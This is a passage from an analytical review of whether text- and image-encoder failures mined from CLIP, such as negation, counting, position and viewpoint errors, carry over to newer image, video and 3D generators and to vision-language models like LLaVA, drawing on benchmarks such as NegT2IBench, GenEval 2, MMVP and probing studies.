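These results support a causal role for CLIP in failures of negation and position, but a new encoder can also introduce new failures. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) studied generators that encode prompts with decoder-only language models, the kind behind most chatbots. These generators handled descriptions near the end of a prompt badly, while generators with T5 did about equally well wherever the description appeared. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared T5-XXL and CLIP with four language models and found that the language models did worse than T5 when the generator received only the output of their last layer.

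### What newer generators use

Generators have moved away from relying on CLIP alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL use only CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, as *oboro* (2025) describes. More recent open generators often use a language model instead. Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, FLUX.2-dev uses a Mistral vision-language model, and the smaller FLUX.2-klein uses a Qwen language model.

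Recent benchmarks test these generators on several of MultiMon's failure categories, but with new prompts. They can show whether a category recurs, but not whether the mined inputs transfer. The generators also differ in size, training data and design, so a performance gap between two of them may not be due to the encoder alone.

### Negation

Failures on negation have persisted in generators without CLIP. For *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) used templates to write 4,800 prompts whose positive and negated versions differ as little as possible, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". They ran the prompts on eleven generator configurations and checked the images with an object detector and other specialised models. An image with no cup fails the prompt "a non-red cup". On 600 images that people had also labelled, the automatic verdicts agreed with the majority label slightly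 more closely than individual annotators agreed with one another.

The table gives the share of correct images when a prompt makes one positive or one negated statement.

| Generator | Text encoder | Positive | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, new encoder | CLIP retrained on negation | 35.7% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9% | 47.5% |
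| Qwen-Image | Vision-language model | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2-dev | Vision-language model | 76.3% | 42.6% |

FLUX.2-dev is twice as accurate as Stable Diffusion 1.5 on positive statements and no better on negated ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may still understand negation less well, because a generator that often fails to draw a red cup on request will also often satisfy "a non-red cup" by accident. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a control prompt that leaves the colour out, which would supply the base failure rate that their comparison lacks.

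But accidental success can't explain the failures of the better generators. Negating a single statement about colour reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 31.3%, averaged over all eleven configurations. Of all failed statements, 41.5% failed because the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

The table also gives little support to the finding that a better CLIP encoder improves negation. The second row uses the retrained encoder from Park and colleagues, which raised the share of correct images by 11 to 15 points in their own tests. Here it raised accuracy on negated statements by 0.2 points. Elfatairy and colleagues don't treat this as a clean test of the encoder, because the two runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 used different guidance scales, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The type of negation may also matter. The prompts from Elfatairy and colleagues deny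 a property or relation of objects that must still appear, so the generator has to draw a cup in a different colour, for example. Cai and colleagues also got a large gain from a retrained encoder, but their prompts asked for scenes with one object missing. A retrained encoder could help a generator leave an object out without helping it much to choose a different property or relation.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of prompts, such as an ambulance on a country road and the same road without an ambulance. For the open generators, both prompts in a pair started from the same random noise. The score is how clearly the object appears with the positive prompt minus how clearly it appears with the negated one. A score of 1 means that the generator draws the object only when the prompt asks for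 it, and 0 means that the negation made no difference. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, FLUX.2-klein scored 0.039, Qwen-Image 0.024 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 0.017. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the only one of the three with a CLIP encoder and scored lowest, but all three scores are so close to 0 that the encoder can explain very little of the failure.

These scores exaggerate the problem somewhat because the automatic judges are imperfect. With CLIP alone as the judge, no open generator scored above 0.004, because CLIP rated images with and without the object almost the same. Gautam and colleagues therefore also asked people to look at images from FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image. They still saw the supposedly absent concept in 87.3% of the negated images, and counted 6.2% of pairs as full successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic score. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact percentages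 are uncertain, but the result is too lopsided to depend on them.

### Counting, position and roles

Image generators have improved greatly on simple prompts about number, colour and position. The best-known benchmark for these is GenEval, whose prompts ask for one or two objects, a colour, a count of two to four, or an object above, below, left or right of another. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge the images because GenEval's automatic checker had become unreliable, underrating newer generators by up to 17.7 points. They tested the original prompts and versions that a language model had expanded with more detail, a common step in recent generators.

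| Generator | Text encoder | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 42.5% | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 56.6% | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-Image | Vision-language model | 92.4% | 94.8% |

The order on the original prompts fits the idea that CLIP limits generators, but the results on the expanded prompts do not. FLUX.1-dev got 26.9% of the original prompts wrong and only 4.7% of the expanded ones, with the same encoders and the same generator. Its encoders can evidently pass on most of what these prompts require if the wording spells it out. A mined failure may therefore not transfer to a system that expands prompts first, because that system's text encoder receives different wording from the prompt that failed on the source model.

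A better text encoder doesn't ensure that a generator positions objects correctly, either. *oboro* says T5 encodes spatial relations more accurately than CLIP. Yet on GenEval's position prompts, according to *Nucleus-Image* (2026), FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.34, although both use T5. Qwen-Image scored 0.76 and the Nucleus-Image model scored 0.85. The true figures are probably higher, because these scores come from the automatic checker, which underrated FLUX.1-dev by 10 points overall and Qwen-Image by 11. Since those errors are similar in size, they are unlikely to account for most of the gap between the two models.

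Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 with harder versions of the same categories: counts up to seven, relations in depth such as "behind", and verbs that link two animals, such as "chasing". Their annotators found that generators still struggled with all three. The best generator got only 35.8% of prompts entirely right, partly because each prompt combines three to ten elements. If errors on the elements were independent, a success rate of about 85% per element would produce that figure.

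Of the prompts in these benchmarks, the verb prompts are the closest to MultiMon's swapped roles. A generator can get "a sheep chasing a pig" wrong by reversing the animals, which is the failure MultiMon found, or by drawing them side by side. The benchmarks therefore show that generators still have trouble with verbs between two participants, but it is less clear how often they reverse the roles.

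Of MultiMon's failure categories, the best current generators largely handle small exact counts and simple positions, at least in short prompts. Negation remains a serious weakness with every encoder tested. None of these benchmarks covers vague quantifiers such as "few" and "many", or the difference between an event and the moment before it. Both were among CLIP's most reliable failures, so it would be worth running MultiMon's original pairs on Qwen-Image or FLUX.2.

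### Closed generators

Two closed systems handled negation better than the open ones. On the prompts they shared with the open generators, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 on Gautam and colleagues' scale, about 3.5 times the open average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar advantage. Midjourney v7, tested on a smaller set of prompts, was indistinguishable from the open generators. All of these scores are far from 1, and the automatic judges again assigned no image pair to the class in which the object appears only when the prompt forbids it.

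We can't attribute the differences to text encoders, because the companies don't disclose which encoders these systems use. A closed system may also expand prompts before generating an image, or have trained on more captions with negation. Kamath and colleagues cite OpenAI's DALL-E 3 paper as an example of prompt expansion, so DALL-E 3's encoder may never have received MultiMon's 27 prompts as written. If DALL-E 3 failed on "a kitchen without refrigerator", the encoder could have failed to represent "without", the expansion could have added a refrigerator, or the generator could have drawn one because kitchens usually have them.

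## Text-to-video and text-to-3D generators

Tong and colleagues conclude that the failures they mined in CLIP's text encoder also transfer to systems that generate video and 3D scenes. Their evidence is much weaker than for images, where they labelled 400 outputs and compared the result with a baseline. For video and 3D, they show only a few outputs, each chosen because it was wrong.

### MultiMon's examples

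Tong and colleagues tested the video generator VideoFusion, which they called the best open-source system of its kind, and the 3D generator Shap-E. For the prompt "a wind turbine at rest", VideoFusion produced a turbine with spinning blades. Shap-E put eight chairs around a dining table instead of four, and produced a stop sign instead of a yield sign.

The road sign came from a version of the search aimed at self-driving cars. In one video from that search, generated for the prompt "a car stops for red light", a car in the background fails to stop. Whether this is a failure is debatable, since the prompt only asks for one car to stop.

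The examples show that both systems can get a mined prompt wrong. They don't give a transfer rate, because Tong and colleagues ran both prompts of each pair, selected one incorrect output, and didn't report how many pairs they tried. If a generator gets only 5% of prompts wrong, someone who runs 50 pairs (100 prompts) will have about five wrong outputs to choose from. The published examples could look the same if the generator failed on most pairs.

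There was no baseline either. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Viewpoint Consistency in 3D Generation via Structure Feature and CLIP Guidance* that systems like Shap-E, which generate 3D output directly from text, generalise poorly because there is little 3D training data. Shap-E may therefore get the number of chairs wrong for many prompts that CLIP represents well. If so, a high failure rate on mined prompts could still mean a lift close to 1.

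### Failures that only video can show

Tong and colleagues point out that "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion" might look identical in a still image. Almost any picture of a turbine satisfies both prompts, so an image generator will nearly always get them right. Videos of the two should differ, so a video generator that confuses the prompts gets at least one wrong.

A new type of output can thus expose a failure that no image test would detect, such as the one the turbine prompt causes. MultiMon can find that prompt because it searches by comparing embeddings and doesn't generate anything.

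Several other pairs on MultiMon's list differ mainly in movement, such as a car driving at a leisurely pace or speeding, and a person slowly stirring a pot or quickly mixing ingredients. Annotators called about 9% of MultiMon's prompts visually identical, but they considered only still images, so some of those pairs may be good tests for a video generator.

The turbine example doesn't show that CLIP caused the error. Most footage of wind turbines presumably shows them turning, so a video generator might generate spinning blades even if its text encoder represented "at rest" correctly.

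### Two ways to inherit a failure

Like an image generator, a video or 3D generator can inherit a failure from its text encoder. Tong and colleagues say that all the systems they tested in their main experiments, including VideoFusion and Shap-E, likely use CLIP.

Text-to-video and text-to-3D generators can inherit failures from image generators. Developers can build a video generator by adapting a trained image generator, and many 3D methods use an image generator to guide the construction of an object. These systems take on the image generator's text encoder and whatever it learned about how things look. An error that appears in both the image generator and the 3D system may therefore come from either the text encoder or this learned visual knowledge.

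The best evidence that a generator can inherit failures from an image model is the "Janus problem", in which a 3D model of a dog, for example, may have a second face where the back of its head should be. Researchers noticed this failure in the output, not through automatic mining, and then looked for the cause.

### How an image model gives a 3D object several faces

The usual method is score distillation, which a 2022 system called DreamFusion introduced. It needs no 3D training data and works as follows:

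1. The program starts with a rough 3D scene, stored as a set of adjustable numbers, and a renderer that can turn the scene into an image from any camera position.
2. It picks a camera position at random and renders one image.
3. It adds random noise to the image, and the image generator predicts that noise from the noisy image and the prompt.
4. The gap between the predicted and the actual noise indicates how the image should change to look more like something the generator would draw for this prompt. The program adjusts the scene in that direction.
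5. It repeats this from new camera positions, typically thousands of times.

The gradient with respect to the scene's parameters *θ* is the average of *w*(*t*) (*ε̂* − *ε*) ∂*x*/∂*θ*. Here *x* is the rendered image, *ε* is the noise added to it, *ε̂* is the predicted noise, and *w*(*t*) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise.

Each step uses a single view and does not compare it with the others. *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (Hong, Ahn and Kim, 2023) expresses the log-probability of a scene as the sum of the log-probabilities of its views from each camera position, up to a constant. If the image generator gives pictures of a dog's face the highest probability, then putting a face on any side of the dog, including the back, raises the total.

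*Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by analysing the objective that score distillation minimises. The objective contains a term that could reward variety, but that term is constant when there is one fixed scene, so the method searches for the most likely image at each camera position separately.

DreamFusion tried to prevent this by adding words like "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's position. *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), a survey, reports that this helps but the problem persists for many prompts. One reason is that the image generators don't reliably follow the added words. According to *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023), an image model asked for the back view of a peacock drew the front. Hong and colleagues got a similar result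 from Stable Diffusion with "Back view of a smiling dog", presumably because a smile is only visible from the front. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the word "back" falls considerably as the prompt gets more complex.

The 3D system simply inherits the peacock failure from the image generator, which gets the prompt wrong. But the image generator can also contribute to a 3D failure without making any mistake. Zhang and colleagues show that most of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "a corgi puppy" are of a dog facing forward, and each of these is correct. This tendency becomes a problem only when score distillation applies it to every side of one object. A search for wrong images would miss this, just as it would miss the wind turbine.

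### How often it happens, and whether the image model is to blame

Three studies measured how often score distillation produces a sound object, and how often it does so after a repair.

| Study | Method | Successful objects | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Score Jacobian Chaining | 29.3% | 68.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | DreamFusion's method | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | ProlificDreamer's method | 19.2% | 55.8% |
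| Zhang and colleagues | DreamFusion | 20% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Magic3D | 25% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LucidDreamer | 20% | 70% |

The studies define success differently. Hong and colleagues counted the faces on 41 objects and accepted those with the right number. Zhang and colleagues report the share of objects with the Janus problem, so the table gives the share without it. Wang and colleagues used human judgements on 120 prompts and chose objects with an obvious front, which makes the task harder than usual. The failure rates of 70% to 85% therefore apply only to animals, people and similar subjects.

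Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the image model by changing only how it guides the scene. They capped how strongly it could alter the scene in a single step and loosened the cap as the object took shape. They also removed words that conflict with the camera position, such as "smiling" when the camera is behind a dog. With these changes, 28 of the 41 objects had the right number of faces, up from 12. They attribute most of the remaining errors to Stable Diffusion's limited ability to interpret words that describe the viewpoint.

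Zhang and colleagues look for the cause in the training images. They sorted a random sample of 6,762 images from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images of the kind used to train Stable Diffusion, by viewpoint and found that front views dominated. They call this bias the root cause of the Janus problem, while *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) calls it "a key factor". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The direct test of the stronger claim would be to retrain an image generator on balanced viewpoints with everything else unchanged, but all of these repairs change the guidance instead.

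Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the failure depends on both the image model and the way the 3D method uses it. When they added a reward for variety between views to the score distillation objective, success rose from 15.0% to 55.8%, even though the image model was still biased.

The text encoder seems to matter less here. Hong and colleagues also applied their repair to DreamFusion guided by DeepFloyd, which uses T5 instead of CLIP, and report that such systems are susceptible to the Janus problem too. They show pictures but give no rate. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP in their repair, skipping an update if CLIP rates the intermediate image as a poor match for "back view". This could only help if CLIP can distinguish the front of an object from its back at least sometimes.

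None of these figures is a transfer rate, because they describe only the finished 3D objects. To calculate one, a study could have the image generator draw the back view of each of Hong and colleagues' 41 subjects, note which it gets wrong, and check whether those subjects are the ones that end up with extra faces. The figures also don't cover the failures in MultiMon's own 3D examples, since the studies didn't score whether a scene contains the right number of chairs or the right road sign.

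### Counting, position and motion in video

Video benchmarks, like the image benchmarks, use new prompts rather than mined ones. *T2V-CompBench* (2024) covers seven kinds of prompt, including counting, spatial relations, matching attributes to objects, matching movements to objects, and attributes that change during the clip, which have no equivalent in a still image. According to *DyST-XL* (2025), each kind has 200 prompts, and automatic judges score every video from 0 to 1. An object detector checks counts and positions, a tracking model checks movement, and vision-language models judge the rest. *T2V-CompBench* found these prompts highly challenging for the video generators of 2024.

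*Can You Count to Nine?* (April 2025) tested video generators on prompts for one to nine objects, with people judging the results. The most accurate, Pika 2.2, got the number right only 50% of the time. Accuracy varied considerably between types of object, and most of the generators drew the individual objects well even when there were too many or too few. Generators released since then may do better.

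Counting is also harder in video than in an image, because the number has to stay right for the whole clip. *When Numbers Speak* (2026) introduces a 210-prompt benchmark for this. A detector counts the objects in each frame, and a video's score is the average over its frames. A clip that shows three dogs for the first half and four for the second would score 50% on a prompt for three. A separate measure tracks how stable the count is. An image generator with the same text encoder can't make the error of changing the count partway through, so some of the failures in video don't come from the encoder.

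### The same prompts in images and video

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison between output types. It collected 1,600 prompts from professional designers and ran all of them through six image generators and 800 of them through four video generators. Three annotators rated how well each output matched its prompt, from 1 (no match) to 5 (exact match).

| Skill | Stable Diffusion XL (image) | DALL-E 3 (image) | ModelScope (video) | Gen2 (video) |
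|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Spatial relations | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Actions | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Counting | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Comparison | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Averaged over all ten systems, the video generators scored about 0.6 points lower than the image generators on spatial relations and 0.5 lower on counting, but only about 0.1 lower on negation. DALL-E 3, which led in nearly every other category, scored 3.0 on negation, the same as Midjourney v6. This is good evidence that negation failures recur in video generators.

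Gen2, the best of the video generators, has almost the same rating as Stable Diffusion XL on each skill. We'd expect this if both systems got their weaknesses from the same source. But Gen2 is a closed product, and two systems of similar overall quality could have similar ratings because some skills are harder than others.

The ratings have other limits. The image averages cover all 1,600 prompts but the video averages cover only 800, so some of the differences may come from the choice of prompts. Each prompt is also labelled with every skill it involves, so a low rating under "counting" may be due to a mistake about colour. All the systems date from 2024 or earlier.

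These prompts were not mined, so a comparison would show whether images and video share failures, not whether MultiMon's inputs transfer. The averages don't show even that, because two systems can have the same average and fail on different prompts. However, the 800 shared prompts have human ratings for both types of output, and the researchers say they will release all of them. With that data, anyone could check how often Gen2 did badly on the prompts where Stable Diffusion XL scored badly. Dividing that share by Gen2's failure rate on all 800 prompts would give a lift from images to video.

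## Vision-language models built on the same vision encoder

Many open VLMs use a pretrained vision encoder and leave it unchanged during training, so two of them can have identical encoders but different language models. Researchers can also keep the language model and change the encoder. This makes it easier than with image generators to find out how much of a failure comes from the shared component.

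Much of this work uses LLaVA or its successor, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA is an open VLM that connects CLIP's vision encoder to the language model Vicuna through a small adapter network.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied MultiMon's idea to images. The researchers searched the large image collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's vision encoder but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions.

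Software found the image pairs, and the researchers wrote questions about a detail that differed between the two images in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average.

People answered 95.7% of the single questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM when tested in autumn 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing.

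LLaVA-1.5's score looks like guesswork, but its errors have a clear pattern. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, tested a smaller LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP after correcting some mislabelled images. They also tested CLIP itself, with the questions rewritten as captions for it to match. Their percentages convert into these counts:

| 150 MMVP pairs | Both right | One right | Neither right |
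|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (expected) | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
| CLIP | 21 | 122 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 109 | 3 |

The two images in a pair have opposite correct answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer to both images on 109 pairs. Its answers differed on the other 41 pairs, and both were correct on 38 of those. Its typical failure is therefore to repeat an answer when the image changes. We would expect this if the encoder had lost the difference between the images, but also if the language model had ignored the image and given a default answer.

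*Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It reports that swapping the answer options (40.3%) or relabelling them with numbers (37.3%) barely changed GPT-4V's score, and concludes that the fault lies in vision. But the score could also stay about the same if the language model leans towards "open" whatever the picture shows.

The study also has no base failure rate, because the researchers wrote no questions about pairs that CLIP separates well. If a VLM answered 75% of such questions correctly, it would still fail on 25% to 50% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5's failure rate of about 75% would then be 1.5 to 3 times the base rate.

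### Nine patterns

The researchers used GPT-4 to describe nine patterns in the MMVP questions. They then built a second test, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs for each pattern, and ran ten CLIP-type models on it. Each model had to match two captions to two images, and random guessing would again score 25%.

| Pattern | OpenAI's CLIP | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
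| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structure and physical features | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* reports that larger models and more training data helped only with colour and state, and that the other seven patterns remained hard for every model. This division is somewhat arbitrary, since several models also reached 53.3% on viewpoint. Each pattern has 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost seven percentage points, and OpenAI's CLIP fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on colour when given larger images. The averages across all nine patterns are more reliable. OpenAI's CLIP averaged 19.3% and the best model 39.3%. The largest model, with five billion parameters,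 averaged 33.3%, less than a model from another family, SigLIP, with under one billion.

Some of the gap between OpenAI's CLIP and the other models is a selection effect, because the researchers chose most of the pairs for confusing that encoder. Every other model still failed on at least 60% of the pairs, so failures mined on one CLIP model largely recurred in models with different weights and training data but a similar training method.

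The researchers scored each VLM on the nine patterns and correlated its scores with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which contain CLIP's encoder. The researchers took this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses pass to the VLMs. But Google's Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, and Google had not said that either contained CLIP. Only GPT-4V had a low correlation, at 0.31. Some patterns may be hard for any vision system, which would produce a correlation without a shared component. And with only nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true one from about 0.1 to 0.9.

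Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, also looked for disagreements between CLIP and DINOv2 in a set of captioned photographs. GPT-3.5 described the failures from the captions, and the final list has 14 faults, including confusion over direction, colour and number. The paper did not test any VLM, so these faults are only candidates for transfer.

### Different answers from nearly equal embeddings

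Li and colleagues dispute the inference that an encoder has lost the information that distinguishes two images if their embeddings are similar. They used What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs of household objects. The photographs differ mainly in where one object is relative to another, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. CLIP's embeddings of two such photographs are almost identical, more so than those of many MMVP pairs, and CLIP chooses between the captions at about chance. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, usually gets both photographs right.

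| | Left/right, set A | On/under | Left/right, set B | Front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CLIP similarity | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.955 | 0.902 |
| CLIP, pairs right | 1.9% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.1% | 60.2% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Phi-3-V | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 13.7% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 80.6% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 41.2% |

The last two rows show VLMs with other language models, also trained with the vision encoder frozen. Phi-3-V is perfect on left and right but gets only 13.7% of the front/behind pairs, on which LLaVA-1.5 is almost perfect. The similarity score doesn't predict the failures either. LLaVA-1.5 did very well on the pairs with the highest similarity and Phi-3-V did worst on those with the lowest, so a tool that mines by similarity alone would have ranked these pairs misleadingly.

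These figures show what the models can do under favourable conditions, because Li and colleagues report results for the wording that worked best for each model. They found that LLaVA-1.5 was sensitive to the wording of the instruction, with low accuracy on one set when the question ended "Answer on or under", so an ordinary user would see more failures.

### How a small difference survives

Cosine similarity reduces the comparison of two vectors to one number. Li and colleagues give the example of (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a similarity of 0.989 even though the first rises where the second falls. A program that checks whether the first entry is smaller than the third tells them apart.

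CLIP's own matching score can't easily do this because it is the cosine between an image's embedding and a caption's. Two image embeddings that point in nearly the same direction get nearly the same score with any caption, so a little noise can reverse the choice. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder's output passes through a two-layer network and then the language model, which can learn to respond strongly to a small difference if it is consistent.

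LLaVA-1.5 also receives more than the single whole-image vector that CLIP uses to measure similarity. Its encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and produces a vector for each, and the language model receives all 576. If a mug moves from one side of a plate to the other, the whole-image vector hardly changes, but the vectors for the patches the mug left and the patches it now occupies should change a great deal. Stable Diffusion has a similar advantage with text because it receives a vector for every token.

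LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on more useful examples, including about 13,000 with phrases such as "on the left". To test whether this explained the gap, Li and colleagues trained CLIP further on the same data, added captions with left and right swapped as wrong answers, and replaced its text encoder with one made from a LLaMA language model. CLIP still picked the correct caption for only about half of the left/right photographs. They conclude that the matching score itself is probably the obstacle, although they didn't train any model from scratch.

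### What remained in the MMVP pairs

If LLaVA-1.5 can read tiny differences, its poor score on MMVP needs another explanation. Li and colleagues looked for information that the model had extracted but not used in its answers. They tested whether the first image made the first option relatively more likely than the second image did, whereas the ordinary test checks which option the model chooses for each image. A model with a strong bias towards "open" can fail the ordinary test and pass this one. CLIP passed on 64.0% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 on 73.3% (110 of 150), compared with 50% for guessing.

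The 110 pairs overstate how much unused signal LLaVA-1.5 had, because they presumably include most of the 38 it had already answered correctly. If they include all 38, it passed on 72 of the other 112, or 64%, compared with the half that a model with no information about those pairs would pass. So LLaVA-1.5 had a usable signal on some of the pairs it had failed, but on many of them the difference may have been lost in the encoder, or at least somewhere before the answer.

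Two further experiments suggest that how the model reads the image contributes to these failures. The first changed only how LLaVA-1.5 chooses words, by comparing each word's probability with and without the image and boosting the words that the image made more likely. Its MMVP score rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, a gain of nine pairs, without any new visual information.

In the second, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to produce a single vector for an image and compared it with captions as CLIP does. The model matched 30.0% of the MMVP pairs when it received the question along with the image, but only 9.3% without the question, below CLIP's 14.0%. A vector made without the question has to serve any possible question, so it leaves out most details, while a model that reads the question can pick out the relevant one. MMVP's pairs come from comparing image vectors made without a question, whereas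 a VLM answers specific questions.

### Failures that start after the encoder

A VLM can also fail where its encoder succeeds. On the COCO-Counterfactuals benchmark, Li and colleagues found that CLIP matched 87.7% of the pairs, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same vision encoder, matched only 57.9%. CLIP had an advantage because the benchmark's developers had used its embeddings to build the set. The gap was smaller on the EqBen-mini benchmark, where CLIP scored 40.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 32.9%.

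*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It compared VLMs' answers with a direct readout of the same models' encoders on visual tasks such as judging depth or finding the matching point in a second picture. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders and often fell close to chance. The visual information stayed readable throughout the model, so the gap didn't come from losing it along the way. Tuning the prompt helped only a little, so poor prompts weren't the main cause either. The researchers also trained the encoder, the adapter and the language model further, one at a time, and training the language model helped most.

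An encoder may thus be adequate for a task that every VLM built on it fails. Mining only the encoder would miss those failures, even though many VLMs could share them.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often errors are of this kind. They asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of an object in more than 6,000 photographs. For each error, a small classifier (a probe) checked whether the model's internal representation of the image supported the right answer over the alternatives, such as "red" over "green" for a traffic light. The image comes before the question in the model's input, so this representation depends on the image alone. The probe found support for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

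A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They blur or partly hide the object, which should remove much of the evidence, and count how often the probe then reports none:

share encoded but unused ≥ 1 − (errors with no evidence found) ÷ (same errors with no evidence found after blurring)

For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. If it found none in only 70% of the blurred images, the share of errors with no evidence would be about 22% (15.6 ÷ 0.70), and at least 78% would be failures to use evidence that was there. The reported lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Both assume that the blurred images are a fair stand-in for images whose evidence the encoder lost.

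In a follow-up test, the researchers increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe measures something real.

These percentages may not carry over to MMVP's failures. Colour was among the easiest patterns for CLIP-type models, and Veikherman and colleagues did not test orientation, counting or viewpoint, where the encoder is a more plausible cause. But comparing the two VLMs is still informative because they don't share an encoder. The LLaVA models tested in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) use CLIP's encoder, while the Qwen models use their own. Both kinds of system have the same weakness in using what their encoders supply.

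Other probing studies suggest that probes can mislead in both directions. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points to evidence that probes can overstate how much a VLM relies on the image, unless researchers also test with the image removed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders and notes that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks that require outlining objects, the visual information inside the language model grew richer over the first two-thirds of its layers and then dropped steeply. The best layer did better than the input from the encoder and adapter, but on three of the tasks it did worse than the original SigLIP encoder, before VLM training had altered it. If training alters the encoder, two VLMs that started from the same one no longer have identical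 encoders.

The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention mechanism in three VLMs built on CLIP to see what each component contributes. They found that CLIP's features already contain semantic information that the language model can use directly, and that the language model can compensate when those features are deficient. A failure in the encoder may therefore appear in a VLM with a weak language model but not in one whose language model is strong.

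### Changing the encoder

The most direct test is to give a VLM a different encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA's in various proportions, retraining the model each time. It also interleaved the two sets of image patches so that the language model reads both.

| System | Visual features | MMVP pairs right | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
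| LLaVA | 25% CLIP, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | Both, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Both, interleaved | 31.3% | 81.8 |

Adding DINOv2 tripled LLaVA's score, so the CLIP encoder was one cause of its failures. The researchers had selected the MMVP pairs because DINOv2 separates them clearly, yet LLaVA still failed on 86.6% of them when it received only DINOv2's features (third row). This may be partly because the language model could not use those features well, as the drop in instruction-following suggests.

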